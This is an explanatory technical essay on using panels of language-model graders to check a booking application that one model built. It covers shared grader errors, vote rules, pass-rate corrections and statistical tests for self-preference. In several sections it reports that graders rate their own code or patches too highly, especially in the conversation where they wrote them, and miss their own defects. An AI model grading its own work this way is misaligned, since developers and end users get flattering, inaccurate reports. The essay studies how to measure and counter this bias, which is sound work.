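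Ding also ran a small check across providers. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as chance would predict. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 out of 12, which could be chance. GPT-4.1 is an old model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, but reasoning may not reduce shared mistakes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning makes wrong answers more consistent.

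In the booking example, the three graders agree on 80 items but are wrong on two of them. Checking the 20 disputed items would find neither error. If the developer also checked 20 of the unanimous items at random, they would have only a 44% chance of finding at least one. It is better to start with the mandatory items and to check by a different method, such as running the code.

### How many graders to pay for, and which to add next

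Three graders are a sensible default. At a correlation of 0.39, the second adds 0.44 of an independent grader, the third 0.25, the fourth 0.16 and the ninth 0.04, although each costs about the same. *RoPoLL* (2026) similarly found that gains levelled off at about three judges in a pool of 13. The paper's calculation uses the correlation between the judges' scores, which is high partly because good judges agree on correct answers, so it may understate how much a fourth judge could add. For most small projects, the money for a fourth grader would be better spent on more known answers or on running more of the application.

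If the developer does want another grader, the most accurate candidate may not be the best choice, because a fourth strong model may add very little if it makes the same mistakes as the first three. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the test of language inference to 32 models, which still counted as only about two votes. They then replaced one or two members of panels made up of the five or seven most accurate models with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the models they removed had mostly repeated the others. That gain is at most about one item in 100, which a developer could hardly notice on a single application.

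The developer can use the planted defects to compare candidates. Graders B and C missed the same four of the 20. Suppose candidate D catches the other 16, while candidate E catches only 13, including three of the four. D is the better grader on its own, but adding E would leave only one defect that every grader misses. The developer should also check how E grades the harmless edits. If it fails six of those 20, it may have caught the three defects only because it fails so much of what it grades.

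A majority vote would lose E's three catches, since B and C would outvote E each time. E is worth adding only if a single "fail" is enough to send an item to a test or a person.

Low overlap isn't enough either, because a weak grader can have low overlap simply by finding little. In Song's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash overlapped less with Claude than GPT-5.4 did, but it was no better overall than Claude reviewing its own work in the same conversation where it wrote it.

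Giving graders different evidence may do more to keep them from sharing mistakes than using different models. In the WebDevJudge experiments, the model that read code and the model that operated the page tended to make opposite mistakes. A third grader that runs the booking application could therefore be more useful than one that reads the same files, if it operates software well. People also seem to err more independently than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators counted as four to six independent votes on the inference tasks.

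The next grader should also differ from the builder. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) studied programs that agents using 23 different models wrote from one specification, and found that their failures fell into a few recurring bug families. A grader that would have written the same bug may well fail to notice it. Kim and colleagues saw this effect on multiple-choice questions when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The marking model accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider. This is another reason to test a new grader on defects that model A really made.

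## Testing whether a model favours its own work

Model A judged that the application met 90 of the 100 booking requirements, while B judged that it met 85 and C 84. Since A built the application, the developer may suspect that A favours its own work. The developer can't tell from these three numbers, because several different things could produce them.

Model A may give its own application a high mark because it is a lenient grader that passes more items in anyone's application. If all three models build an application and A gives its own the top mark, A's may be the best, in which case an impartial grader would also give it the top mark.

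Self-preference means that a grader marks its own output higher than the quality warrants. This can happen even when the grader doesn't recognise the code as its own, because it may favour code written in its own style. That preference can extend to the work of other models from the same provider. A model may also pass a defect in its own code because the misunderstanding that caused the defect keeps it from noticing it.

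A grader with self-attribution bias gives the same code a higher mark when the conversation presents it as the grader's own earlier work. Grading the code in a new conversation should remove this effect, but any self-preference would remain, because it depends on the code itself.

### The builder-by-grader table

Separating leniency, quality and self-preference takes more than one builder. Suppose B and C also build booking applications from the same requirements, and every model scores all three out of 10:

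| | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's program | 8.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| B's program | 7.5 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| C's program | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

In this invented example, A's and B's programs are equally good, and C's is 1 point worse. B and C are stricter graders than A. Compared with A, B marks every program half a point lower and C marks every program 1 point lower. Each model then adds 1 point to its own program.

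The gap between a model's mark for its own program and the average mark from the other two graders depends on the model's leniency as well as its bias. A gives its own program 8.5 and the other two give it an average of 6.75, a gap of 1.75. The gap is 1.0 for B and 0.25 for C. A therefore looks seven times as biased as C, although both add one point to their own program's mark. A's leniency widens its gap, and C's strictness hides most of its bias.

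Comparing a grader's mark for its own program with its marks for the others is no better. A and B each mark their own program 1.5 points higher, while C appears to have no bias because its program really is worse.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) applied the first check. It measured how even-handedly models write about political topics in different languages, and three of the models also served as candidate judges. Gemini rated its own answers 0.45 percentage points lower than the other two judges did on average, which the paper presents as a sign that Gemini did not inflate its own results. But Gemini and the OpenAI judge differed by 11.3 points in their overall ratings. When judges differ that much in strictness, a gap near zero could mean no bias, or a bias that the difference in strictness happens to cancel out.

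The double difference solves this problem by using two graders and two programs. A scores its own program 1.5 points higher than B does. On B's program, A scores 0.5 points lower than B does. If A were simply more lenient than B, the gap between them would be the same on both programs. Half the change in the gap is the average self-preference of the two models:

$$\frac{(8.5 - 7.0) - (7.5 - 8.0)}{2} = 1$$

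To see why this works, write the mark that grader $j$ gives program $i$ as

$$m_{ij} = q_i + \ell_j + b_j \quad \text{if } i = j, \qquad m_{ij} = q_i + \ell_j \quad \text{otherwise}$$

where $q_i$ is the program's quality, $\ell_j$ is the grader's leniency towards everyone, and $b_j$ is the bonus it gives itself. Subtracting B's mark from A's on the same program cancels the quality. Subtracting the second gap from the first cancels the leniency:

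$$(m_{AA} - m_{AB}) - (m_{BA} - m_{BB}) = (\ell_A - \ell_B + b_A) - (\ell_A - \ell_B - b_B) = b_A + b_B$$

Two models reveal only the sum of their bonuses. A might add 2 points and B none, and the result would be the same. A third model helps to divide the sum. The double difference is 1 for each of the three pairs in the table, so A's own bonus is

$$D_{AB} + D_{AC} - D_{BC} = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$$

where $D_{AB}$ is the double difference for A and B, and so on.

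If only A builds an application, the table has a single row, with scores of 8.5 from A, 7.0 from B and 6.5 from the third grader. A's score could be 1.5 points higher than B's because A is that much more lenient with all work, or because A is 0.5 points more lenient and adds 1 point for its own work. Adding more graders wouldn't show which explanation is right. The developer needs to see how A grades applications it didn't build.

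Leaving out each builder's marks for its own program also skews the comparison. A's program then averages 6.75 and B's equally good program averages 7.0, because A, the lenient grader, still marks B's program but not its own.

### Models from the same family

The double difference can miss self-preference if the two models also like each other's work. Suppose A and B come from the same provider, and each adds a point to the other's program as well as its own. A's mark for B's program rises to 8.5, and B's mark for A's program rises to 8.0. The double difference becomes

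$$\frac{(8.5 - 8.0) - (8.5 - 8.0)}{2} = 0$$

Comparing A with C, which comes from another provider, still gives 1, so the comparison should be between models from different providers. A developer who wants to measure family preference separately needs at least two models from A's provider and one from another.

Another check is to remove a whole family of graders and see whether the conclusions change. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) did this in a study of how sixty language models behave when a user pushes them. Six models, two each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, labelled the conversations, and the study also compared the behaviour of those companies' models. It rebuilt the combined labels three times, each time without one company's graders, and all the differences between companies remained. Differences in how strict the graders are don't distort this check, because the same graders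 are removed from every model's results. The check shows whether the findings depend on a family preference, but not how large that preference is.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that someone who knows the graders' origins could assemble a panel that favours one model family.

### Noise and taste

Real marks are less tidy than the table. Suppose A passes 90 of the 100 requirements in its own application and 82 in B's, while B passes 85 in A's and 87 in its own. The double difference is

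$$\frac{(90 - 85) - (82 - 87)}{2} = 5$$

percentage points. If the two graders disagree on 15 items in each application, and the items are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 10 points. A hundred requirements and two applications are therefore barely enough to detect a bias of 5 points.

The formula also assumes that the graders judge programs by the same criteria. If A gives higher marks for thorough documentation and B for short code, each will probably write programs that meet its own criteria and mark them higher. The double difference will then be positive even if neither model gives its own work an unfair advantage.

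Barkhordar and Thapa found this pattern in short Python programs. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged pairs of programs, one its own and one by DeepSeek, and Gemini judged the same pairs as a neutral party. Claude chose its own program 11.8 percentage points more often than Gemini chose Claude's. Better code doesn't explain the difference, because the combined self-preference of Claude and DeepSeek was about the same, 11.4 points, on the 228 problems where both programs passed the tests or both failed.

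Documentation explains Claude's preference much better. Claude documented its code and DeepSeek mostly didn't. Claude chose the documented program 76% of the time, and Gemini chose it 70% of the time. When the rival program was by Gemini, which also documents its code, Claude showed no preference for its own. DeepSeek preferred the other model's program in every pairing, 62% to 72% of the time. Claude's preference disappeared once the researchers removed such differences in style, and the combined figure fell to 4.3 points, which could be due to chance.

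Gemini's scores also reflect its preferences, so the 11.8 points depend partly on how much it rewards documentation. Only the combined figure, a form of the double difference, does not require a neutral judge.

Claude's preference is reasonable if the rubric item concerns documentation, but unfair if the item is whether two customers can book the same slot. Checking marks against known answers can separate reasonable preferences from unfair ones. If model A passes an item in its own application that a sound test shows to be broken, its mark is too high, regardless of its preferences.

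The double difference also works on catch rates. Suppose testing reveals 20 defects that A made in its application and 20 that B made in its own:

| | A catches | B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 20 defects in A's application | 9 | 13 |
| 20 defects in B's application | 14 | 12 |

The result is ((9 − 13) − (14 − 12)) / 2 = −3, so on average each model catches 3 fewer of its own 20 defects, or 15 percentage points fewer. Taste can't explain this, because every item really is defective, but chance still could, because the uncertainty is about 19 points either way if the graders disagree on 8 of the 20 defects in each application. The test also needs defects that the models really made, not planted ones.

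### Grading in the conversation where the code was written

Self-attribution bias is easier to isolate because the same model can grade the same code in two conversations. The code's quality and the model's strictness and taste then stay the same.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families, including related open-weight models. In the main experiment on correctness, the models wrote patches for real open-source projects and rated how likely the patches were to be correct on a ten-point scale. The projects' tests showed which patches were correct. The researchers chose problems that a weaker Llama model had failed, so that the models would have plausible wrong patches to judge.

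Each model rated patches in three settings. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the second, the model wrote the patch and rated it in the same reply. In the third, the patch appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

In the baseline, where the model rated patches in a new conversation, its ratings separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly, with an ROC-AUC of 0.99. The ROC-AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its previous reply, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. A bad patch would therefore outrank a good one about 1% of the time in a new conversation and 11% of the time in the same reply.

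The bias mainly raised the ratings of wrong patches. Ratings of correct patches rose less, partly because they were already high. This makes the bias worse than leniency that raises all ratings equally, which the developer could correct by raising the pass mark. If the ratings of wrong patches move closer to those of correct ones, no pass mark separates the two as well as before.

Telling models who wrote a patch had little effect on their ratings. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in new conversations and told them that they had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings under these three conditions were typically within half a point of each other. Hiding A's name therefore does not prevent this bias if A grades in the conversation where it built the software. Grading in a new conversation probably protects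 against the bias even if A's name is visible. Changing how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason had no consistent effect on the bias. The study found similar bias when models judged how risky their own actions were.

The bias is also easy to overlook when testing a grader. When a model rated another model's patches in the same conversational settings, the ROC-AUC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tested model A by putting code that A didn't write into A's build conversation might therefore wrongly conclude that A would grade its own code well there too.

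These figures appear to come from one pairing, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, not from an average over all ten models. Every model showed the effect on at least one task, but not every model showed it on all of them. The baseline of 0.99 is surprisingly high, since the best grader in the Aizu contest study reached 0.924 on much shorter programs. These patches may have been unusually easy to tell apart. Each patch came from a single step, whereas an agent may spend hours building an application, so this study doesn't show whether a long build conversation makes the bias stronger or weaker.

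The developer can measure the effect by having A grade the booking application in a new conversation and again at the end of the build conversation. Suppose 12 verdicts change, 10 from fail to pass and 2 from pass to fail. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence of self-attribution bias, though the build conversation also contains information about what A intended, which may legitimately change a few verdicts. Testing the 12 items would show which verdicts were right.

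### How much is left after allowing for quality

Strong models choose their own answers more often than weak models do. They also write better answers, so this alone is no evidence of bias.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used problems with known answers to test whether a model's preference for its own answers was deserved. Eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair presented in both orders. One set of problems required short Python programs, which the researchers ran against tests.

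On the programming problems, models that were better at writing correct code were also better at judging it, with a correlation of 0.90. Most of the strong models' self-preference was also justified. When exactly one of the two programs was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was right 85% of the time.

But when its own program was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 63% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model's program is seldom the wrong one. The 63% figure matters more for the hairdresser because only A's broken features need a strict grader.

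Reasoning before the verdict reduced these bad choices. The table shows how often models chose their own wrong program over a correct one:

| Judge | Immediate verdict | Short reasoning | Related model that reasons at length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 21% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 35% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48% | 33% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 54% | 42% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50% | 30% | 5% |

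The last column overstates the effect of reasoning alone, because the judge and the programs changed along with the amount of reasoning. The researchers used versions of these models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and each version judged its own programs. Still, nearly all current graders reason at length, so the last column is probably closer to their behaviour than the first.

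Chen and colleagues' control doesn't account for the possibility that a model unable to solve a problem is also unable to recognise the right answer. If such a model chooses its own wrong program half the time, it may be guessing.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge again compared the wrong answer with the correct one. The question was just as hard, but the judge no longer had its own work to favour. Only the difference between the two results counted as self-preference.

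These are some of the results for code:

| Judge | Chance of choosing its own wrong program | Excess over another model's wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7% | 9.0 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.0% | 8.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 1.0 point |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15.3% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.1% | −0.4 points |

On average, the 11 judges of code had about a 33% chance of choosing their own wrong program, only about 4 points above the control. This excess was statistically significant for 7 of the 11. Across all the tasks, which also included mathematics, translation and summaries, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after applying the control.

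Controlling for hard questions also changed which judges looked worst. Qwen2.5 3B had the highest raw figure for code but showed no self-preference after the control. Qwen2.5 72B had one of the lower raw figures but the most self-preference left after it. Larger models tended to have more self-preference left, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

Roytburg and colleagues were less optimistic about reasoning than Chen and colleagues. Under the stricter control, asking judges to reason step by step reduced self-preference in some cases but seemed to increase it in Qwen models. However, they tested only ordinary models told to reason, while the largest improvements in the earlier study came from models trained to reason at length.

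The 10.4% figure is reassuring about whether models favour their own work, but less so for a developer who wants the defects found. If A passes a broken cancellation page because it doesn't understand cancellations, the control correctly doesn't count this as favouritism, but the hairdresser still gets a broken page. This is another case of shared errors, and a different grader is needed whether or not the cause is favouritism.

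### Answers of nearly equal quality

Another way to allow for quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to 20 models, each of which answered 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

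Each model then compared its own answers with equally good answers from other models, in both orders. A comparison counted towards the model's rate only if it chose its own answer both times. The researchers subtracted a baseline from this rate, which was how often the same model chose a given answer both times when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of comparisons, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

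Eight models favoured their own work, nine favoured other models' work, and three showed almost no preference. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that A is too lenient on its own work. It may be too harsh, in which case correcting for leniency would make its marks worse.

Pairs scored as equal may still differ in quality, because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, about twice the 0.25-point threshold for treating a pair as equal. As a check, three experts sorted the answers by quality. On deliberately hard cases, their judgements of whether two answers were equal matched the automatic ones 79.8% of the time.

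The baseline also doesn't fully remove the effect of a judge's taste. It averages over many pairs of other models' answers, so it mainly reflects how consistently a judge makes the same choice when the order of the answers changes. A judge that likes long answers and writes them will still appear to favour itself. Only 3 of the 100 questions involved code, too few to draw conclusions about grading software. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate self-preference from preference for models in the same family.

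The study's proposed remedy was to have the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, rather than score each answer as a whole. The majority of the five choices decided the result. This reduced the bias of four self-favouring models by 31.5% on average. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first sometimes increased the bias slightly. Narrow yes-or-no rubric items may help for a similar reason, since they leave a grader less room to let a general liking for the code affect every verdict, but the study did not test them.

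### Evidence from real code reviews

These experiments mostly used short answers and models that are now old. Two studies of pull requests come closer to ordinary software work, though neither isolates self-preference.

Caridad (2026), in *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, reports a test by Greptile, a company that sells AI code review. Caridad collected 500 pull requests written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 500 written with Codex, OpenAI's. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 then reviewed each one three times. The table shows the share of known serious bugs that each found:

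| | Opus 4.7 found | GPT-5.5 found |
|---|---|---|
| Code written with Claude Code | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Code written with Codex | 53.7% | 50.5% |

Each model found 2 to 3 percentage points fewer bugs in its own product's code than the other model did. The double difference is ((60.0 − 62.0) − (53.7 − 50.5)) / 2 = −2.6 points.

The article's title could mislead readers, because Opus was worse at reviewing its own code only in comparison with GPT-5.5. Opus found a larger share of the bugs in Claude's code than in Codex's, though the bugs in Codex's code seem to have been harder for both models to find.

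Caridad suggests that each model misses the kinds of bugs it tends to write. Missing behaviour made up 35% of the bugs in Claude's code and 24% of those in Codex's, and GPT-5.5 was better than Opus at finding such bugs. The same pattern holds in six of the eight bug categories, but it seems too weak to explain the whole result. Applying each reviewer's success rate in every category to the two mixes of bugs gives a double difference of only about 0.6 points, which leaves most of the 2.6 points unexplained. This calculation is rough because the mixes include less serious bugs.

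Chance could account for some of the rest. The two sets contained about 1,500 known bugs in total, only some of which were serious, and Caridad gives no margin of error. A language model matched the reviewers' comments to the known bugs. The test counted the bugs the reviewers found but not their false alarms. Greptile also has a commercial interest in the result, since it built a feature that sends code to a reviewer from the other company. The direction of the effect is plausible, but given that interest and the small difference, the result isn't strong evidence.

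Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, studied a much larger sample: 248,641 pull requests that one AI product had written and the same or another AI product had reviewed. They compared how many comments each reviewer left:

| Reviewer | Average comments on other products' code | Average comments on its own product's code |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 |
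| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 |

Three of the four products left 58% to 65% more comments on code they had written themselves, mostly because a minority of those pull requests received very many comments. The typical pull request received a similar number either way, and the differences were small or negligible by the researchers' measure of effect size. The higher counts are therefore weak evidence that the products are harder on their own work, even if comments are treated as criticisms.

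The study also couldn't control for differences in the code. A pull request that Copilot both wrote and reviewed may be larger, or come from a different kind of project, than one that Codex wrote and Copilot reviewed. Even CodeRabbit, which only reviews code, suggested restructuring working code in 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests but only 10.5% of those on Copilot's. It has no code of its own to favour, so the difference probably reflects the code, the projects or their settings.

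A product that reviews its own work also isn't always a model reviewing its own work. Copilot can run models from several companies, so one model may have written a pull request and an unrelated one reviewed it. The number of comments doesn't show whether the comments were right. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb don't claim that the products favour or disfavour themselves. Their data are best used to show how common self-review is, since 208,145 of the pull requests were reviewed by the product that wrote them.

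### When the grader settles a dispute

Self-preference could also affect a model that decides between other graders' verdicts. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026) checked for this in a task unrelated to software. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google labelled students' answers to a survey, and another Anthropic model settled 311 cases. Its final labels overlapped least with those of the Anthropic grader, averaging 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.77 for Google's and 0.81 for OpenAI's.

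The adjudicator agreed least with the grader from its own provider, so there was no direct sign of favouritism. This is reassuring but not conclusive. If the Anthropic grader's labels were much worse than the others', the adjudicator could favour them slightly and still reject more of them. The plain gap in the builder-by-grader table fails for the same reason. Known answers for a sample of the 311 cases would show whether the adjudicator had favoured the Anthropic grader.

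### What the booking developer can afford to measure

A full table for the booking application would require building two more applications and collecting 900 verdicts instead of 300. A smaller test would have all three models build only one part, such as the cancellation page. If the page has 20 requirements, the three graders would give only 180 verdicts. Every grader should see copies without the builder's name, in new conversations, so that the table measures self-preference without self-attribution bias.

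A test this small can reveal a large bias, such as a model passing nearly everything it wrote and failing much of what the others wrote, but not a bias of the size Caridad reports. If 10 of 100 requirements are defective, a detection rate 2.6 percentage points lower adds only about a quarter of a pass on average.

A developer who regularly uses model A can better test whether it favours its own work by saving the real defects from each project and every grader's verdict on them. The records should include defects in other models' code. Otherwise, the developer can tell that A misses some defects, but not whether it misses more in its own code.

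## Combining the grades and reporting the result

Models A, B and C agree on 80 of the 100 booking requirements. For the other 20, the developer needs a rule that turns three marks into one verdict, and different rules give very different results.

Suppose all three graders pass 76 requirements, two of the three pass another 11, only one passes another 9, and none passes the last 4. In the earlier example, known answers showed that 90 requirements were sound and 10 were defective. Four possible rules would then do this:

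| Rule | Items passed | Defects caught, of 10 | Sound items wrongly failed, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail an item only if all three fail it | 96 | 3 | 1 |
| Follow the majority | 87 | 6 | 7 |
| Fail an item if any grader fails it | 76 | 9 | 15 |
| Accept unanimous verdicts and have a person settle the rest | 90 | 9 | 1 |

The first rule makes 8 mistakes to the majority's 11, but 7 of the 8 are missed defects. It might suit a builder that automatically rewrites whatever fails, because a false alarm could then break working code, but it would be a poor way to decide whether the application is ready for customers.

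A majority vote works when each grader is right more than half the time, on both defective and sound items, and the graders don't share many mistakes. Grader A caught only half of the defects, so it doesn't meet the first condition.

Letting any single grader fail an item works when a missed defect does much more harm than a false alarm and the graders rarely fail sound work. As the panel grows, this rule fails more sound items. If each grader wrongly fails 5% of sound items and the errors are independent, three graders together fail 14% of them and fourteen graders fail 51%. A large panel therefore needs a higher threshold, such as four votes to fail, and the developer needs items whose correct grades are known to set it.

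Sending the disputed items to a person gives the best result in the table, but it takes 20 checks and assumes the person is always right. It also doesn't correct the two mistakes that all three graders share.

### Three rules and one disputed item

For example, the graders disagreed on the requirement that only the hairdresser can see customers' phone numbers. B failed it after finding the numbers in the calendar data, while A and C passed it.

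A majority vote passes the item, and a veto by any one grader fails it. The third rule weights each mark by the grader's measured record. B fails 70% of defective items but only about 9% of sound ones, so a fail from B multiplies the odds of a defect by about 7.9. A passes 50% of defective items and 94% of sound ones, so its pass multiplies the odds by 0.53. C's pass multiplies them by 0.45. Before grading, the odds of a defect are 1 to 9, so they become

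$$\frac{1}{9} \times 0.53 \times 7.9 \times 0.45 \approx 0.21$$

which is a probability of about 17%. The weighted vote therefore passes the item too, though with a one-in-six chance that customers' phone numbers are public.

Even that estimate is probably too optimistic, because the calculation treats the graders' errors as independent. A and C tend to miss the same defects, so C's pass adds little to A's. Leaving out C's mark, the probability of a defect is 32%. In the example, B was the only grader to fail four of the items, and two of those four were defective.

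Two of the three rules let the leak through, even though the developer can check for it with a one-minute test. A person should clearly review any item about private data, but a majority vote could reasonably decide a disputed item about the wording of a reminder.

Simpler weighting schemes give each grader one weight based on its overall accuracy $p$, usually $\log(p/(1-p))$. With three graders and yes-or-no marks, these weights change the result only if one grader outweighs the other two combined. If the graders are right 90%, 89% and 86% of the time, the weighted vote always matches a plain majority. If they are right 95%, 80% and 80% of the time, the first grader has a weight of 2.94 and the other two have a combined weight of 2.77, so the first grader decides every item.

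Weights are more useful in larger panels and for comparing programs in pairs. *Who can we trust?* describes a method that estimates each judge's reliability from the comparisons, without human marks. The method consistently beat plain averaging on tests of generated text.

### Fourteen judges and feedback on 366 programs

The best test of a veto is *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the National University of Singapore. It used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen language models each wrote feedback on every program, telling the student which lines were wrong and how to fix them. All 14 then judged every piece of feedback, including their own, as valid or invalid. Because they judged feedback on code rather than the code itself, the results may not carry over to a panel that grades an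 application.

Experts marked the feedback from six of the models, spending about 200 hours on five of them. About 7.5% of the comments were invalid because they gave wrong advice or referred to code that didn't exist.

Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but passed the fewest valid ones, 83.8%. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges.

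The researchers wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. They compared each method's estimate with the experts' figure for the six models and reported the largest gap:

| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority of the 14 judges | 14.8 |
| Majority, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Veto by any 4 of the 14, after the same repair | 2.8 |
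| Correction fitted to the experts' marks | 1.2 |

Majority voting helped little at first, mostly because of missing verdicts. About 9.7% of the verdicts were unusable, often because a judge had not copied the comment or its line number correctly. A comment needed eight passes to count as valid, so every missing verdict counted against it. Matching the text more loosely reduced the share of missing verdicts to 3.5% and the error to 4.8 points. Missing verdicts affected the veto much less because it counted only explicit fails.

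The veto's error was only 2.8 points, but it caught just 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority. Its estimates were close because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out. Out of 100 typical comments, it would wrongly pass about 5 and wrongly fail about 4, so the share it passed would be only one point too high. If a panel like this graded the booking application, the hairdresser could get an accurate total and a badly wrong list of faults.

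The researchers also chose the threshold of four out of 14 graders using the same expert marks they tested it on, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new feedback. That threshold has no exact equivalent on a panel of three, where a minority can only be one grader.

The fitted correction works differently. It assumes that model $i$ produces a share $g_i$ of valid comments and that judge $j$ has a true-pass rate $T_j$ and a catch rate $C_j$. The judge should then pass this share of the model's comments:

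$$P_{ij} = g_i T_j + (1-g_i)(1-C_j)$$

The correction uses a program to estimate 42 unknown values from 196 pass rates, one for each pairing of 14 models and 14 judges. Without any expert marks, its largest error was 15.8 points, because either good feedback or a lenient judge can produce a high pass rate. With expert marks for one model, the correction did about as well as the best veto, and with marks for five, its largest error fell to 1.2 points.

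Comparing 2.8 with 1.2 makes the correction look slightly better than it is, because 2.8 is the largest of the veto's six errors and 1.2 is an average over six tests. Each test fitted the correction on five models and tested it on the sixth.

These judges date from mid-2025 or earlier. Farrag's newer graders caught about 99% of the bugs in short functions, so developers should not expect a catch rate below 25% today. The study is more useful as a warning that a panel can estimate a total well while missing most of the faults.

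### Correcting a pass rate

The same reasoning can correct the pass rate of a single grader. If a share $s$ of the items is sound, the grader passes $sT$ sound items and $(1-s)(1-C)$ defective ones. Solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{\text{observed pass rate} + C - 1}{T + C - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM graders.

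Grader A passed 90 of the 100 booking items. Suppose the developer has no known answers and assumes that A is as lenient as the Singapore judges, with a true-pass rate of 0.96 and a catch rate of 0.25. The estimate is then

$$\frac{0.90 + 0.25 - 1}{0.96 + 0.25 - 1} = \frac{0.15}{0.21} \approx 0.71$$

or 71 sound items. If the catch rate is 0.20, the estimate falls to about 63, and if it is 0.30, the estimate rises to about 77. The uncertainty in the rates must therefore carry through to the result. If the developer had measured the catch rate on 20 defects, of which A caught 5, its 95% interval would run from 11% to 47%. The number of sound items could then be anywhere from about 17 to 86.

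In this example, the right answer is 90. A's own rates, 94.4% and 50%, must give exactly 90 because they come from the same 100 items. The total was already correct, and applying the borrowed rates made it wrong by 19 items.

A stricter grader can make the application look worse than it is. B passed 85 items, five fewer than were sound. In general, the raw pass rate is too high when the true share is below

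$$\frac{1-C}{(1-T)+(1-C)}$$

and too low when it is above. The crossover is about 77% for B and 95% for a grader with the Singapore rates.

Lee and colleagues also show how to calculate the uncertainty. If the grader marks $n$ items, passes a share $p$ of them, and has been tested on $m_d$ known defects and $m_s$ known sound items, then approximately

$$\text{Var}(s) = \frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-s)^2\frac{C(1-C)}{m_d} + s^2\frac{T(1-T)}{m_s}}{(T+C-1)^2}$$

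Suppose B catches 15 of the 20 planted defects and passes 19 of the 20 harmless edits. The corrected estimate is 86 sound items, and the 95% interval runs from about 70 to 100.

Under this formula, using 80 defects instead of 20 would hardly narrow the interval, but using 80 harmless edits would narrow it from about 16 points either way to 12, because most of the application is sound and small errors in the true-pass rate affect many items. Lee and colleagues suggest testing about ten items of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. That advice is for estimating the total, so a developer who mainly wants to know whether B misses serious faults still needs more defects.

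The correction is unreliable when $T + C - 1$ is close to zero. At zero, the grader passes sound and defective items equally often, so its marks don't distinguish between them. The correction also can't identify the defective items, which is what the hairdresser needs. Its main use is to show that a total is less certain than it looks.

### Why borrowed rates are dangerous

It is tempting to measure a grader's rates once and reuse them for every builder. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong. One test compared two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. These are Gemma's estimated leads when Mistral Large was the judge:

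| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw marks | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Same correction, separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Adjusted hand-checked sample | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

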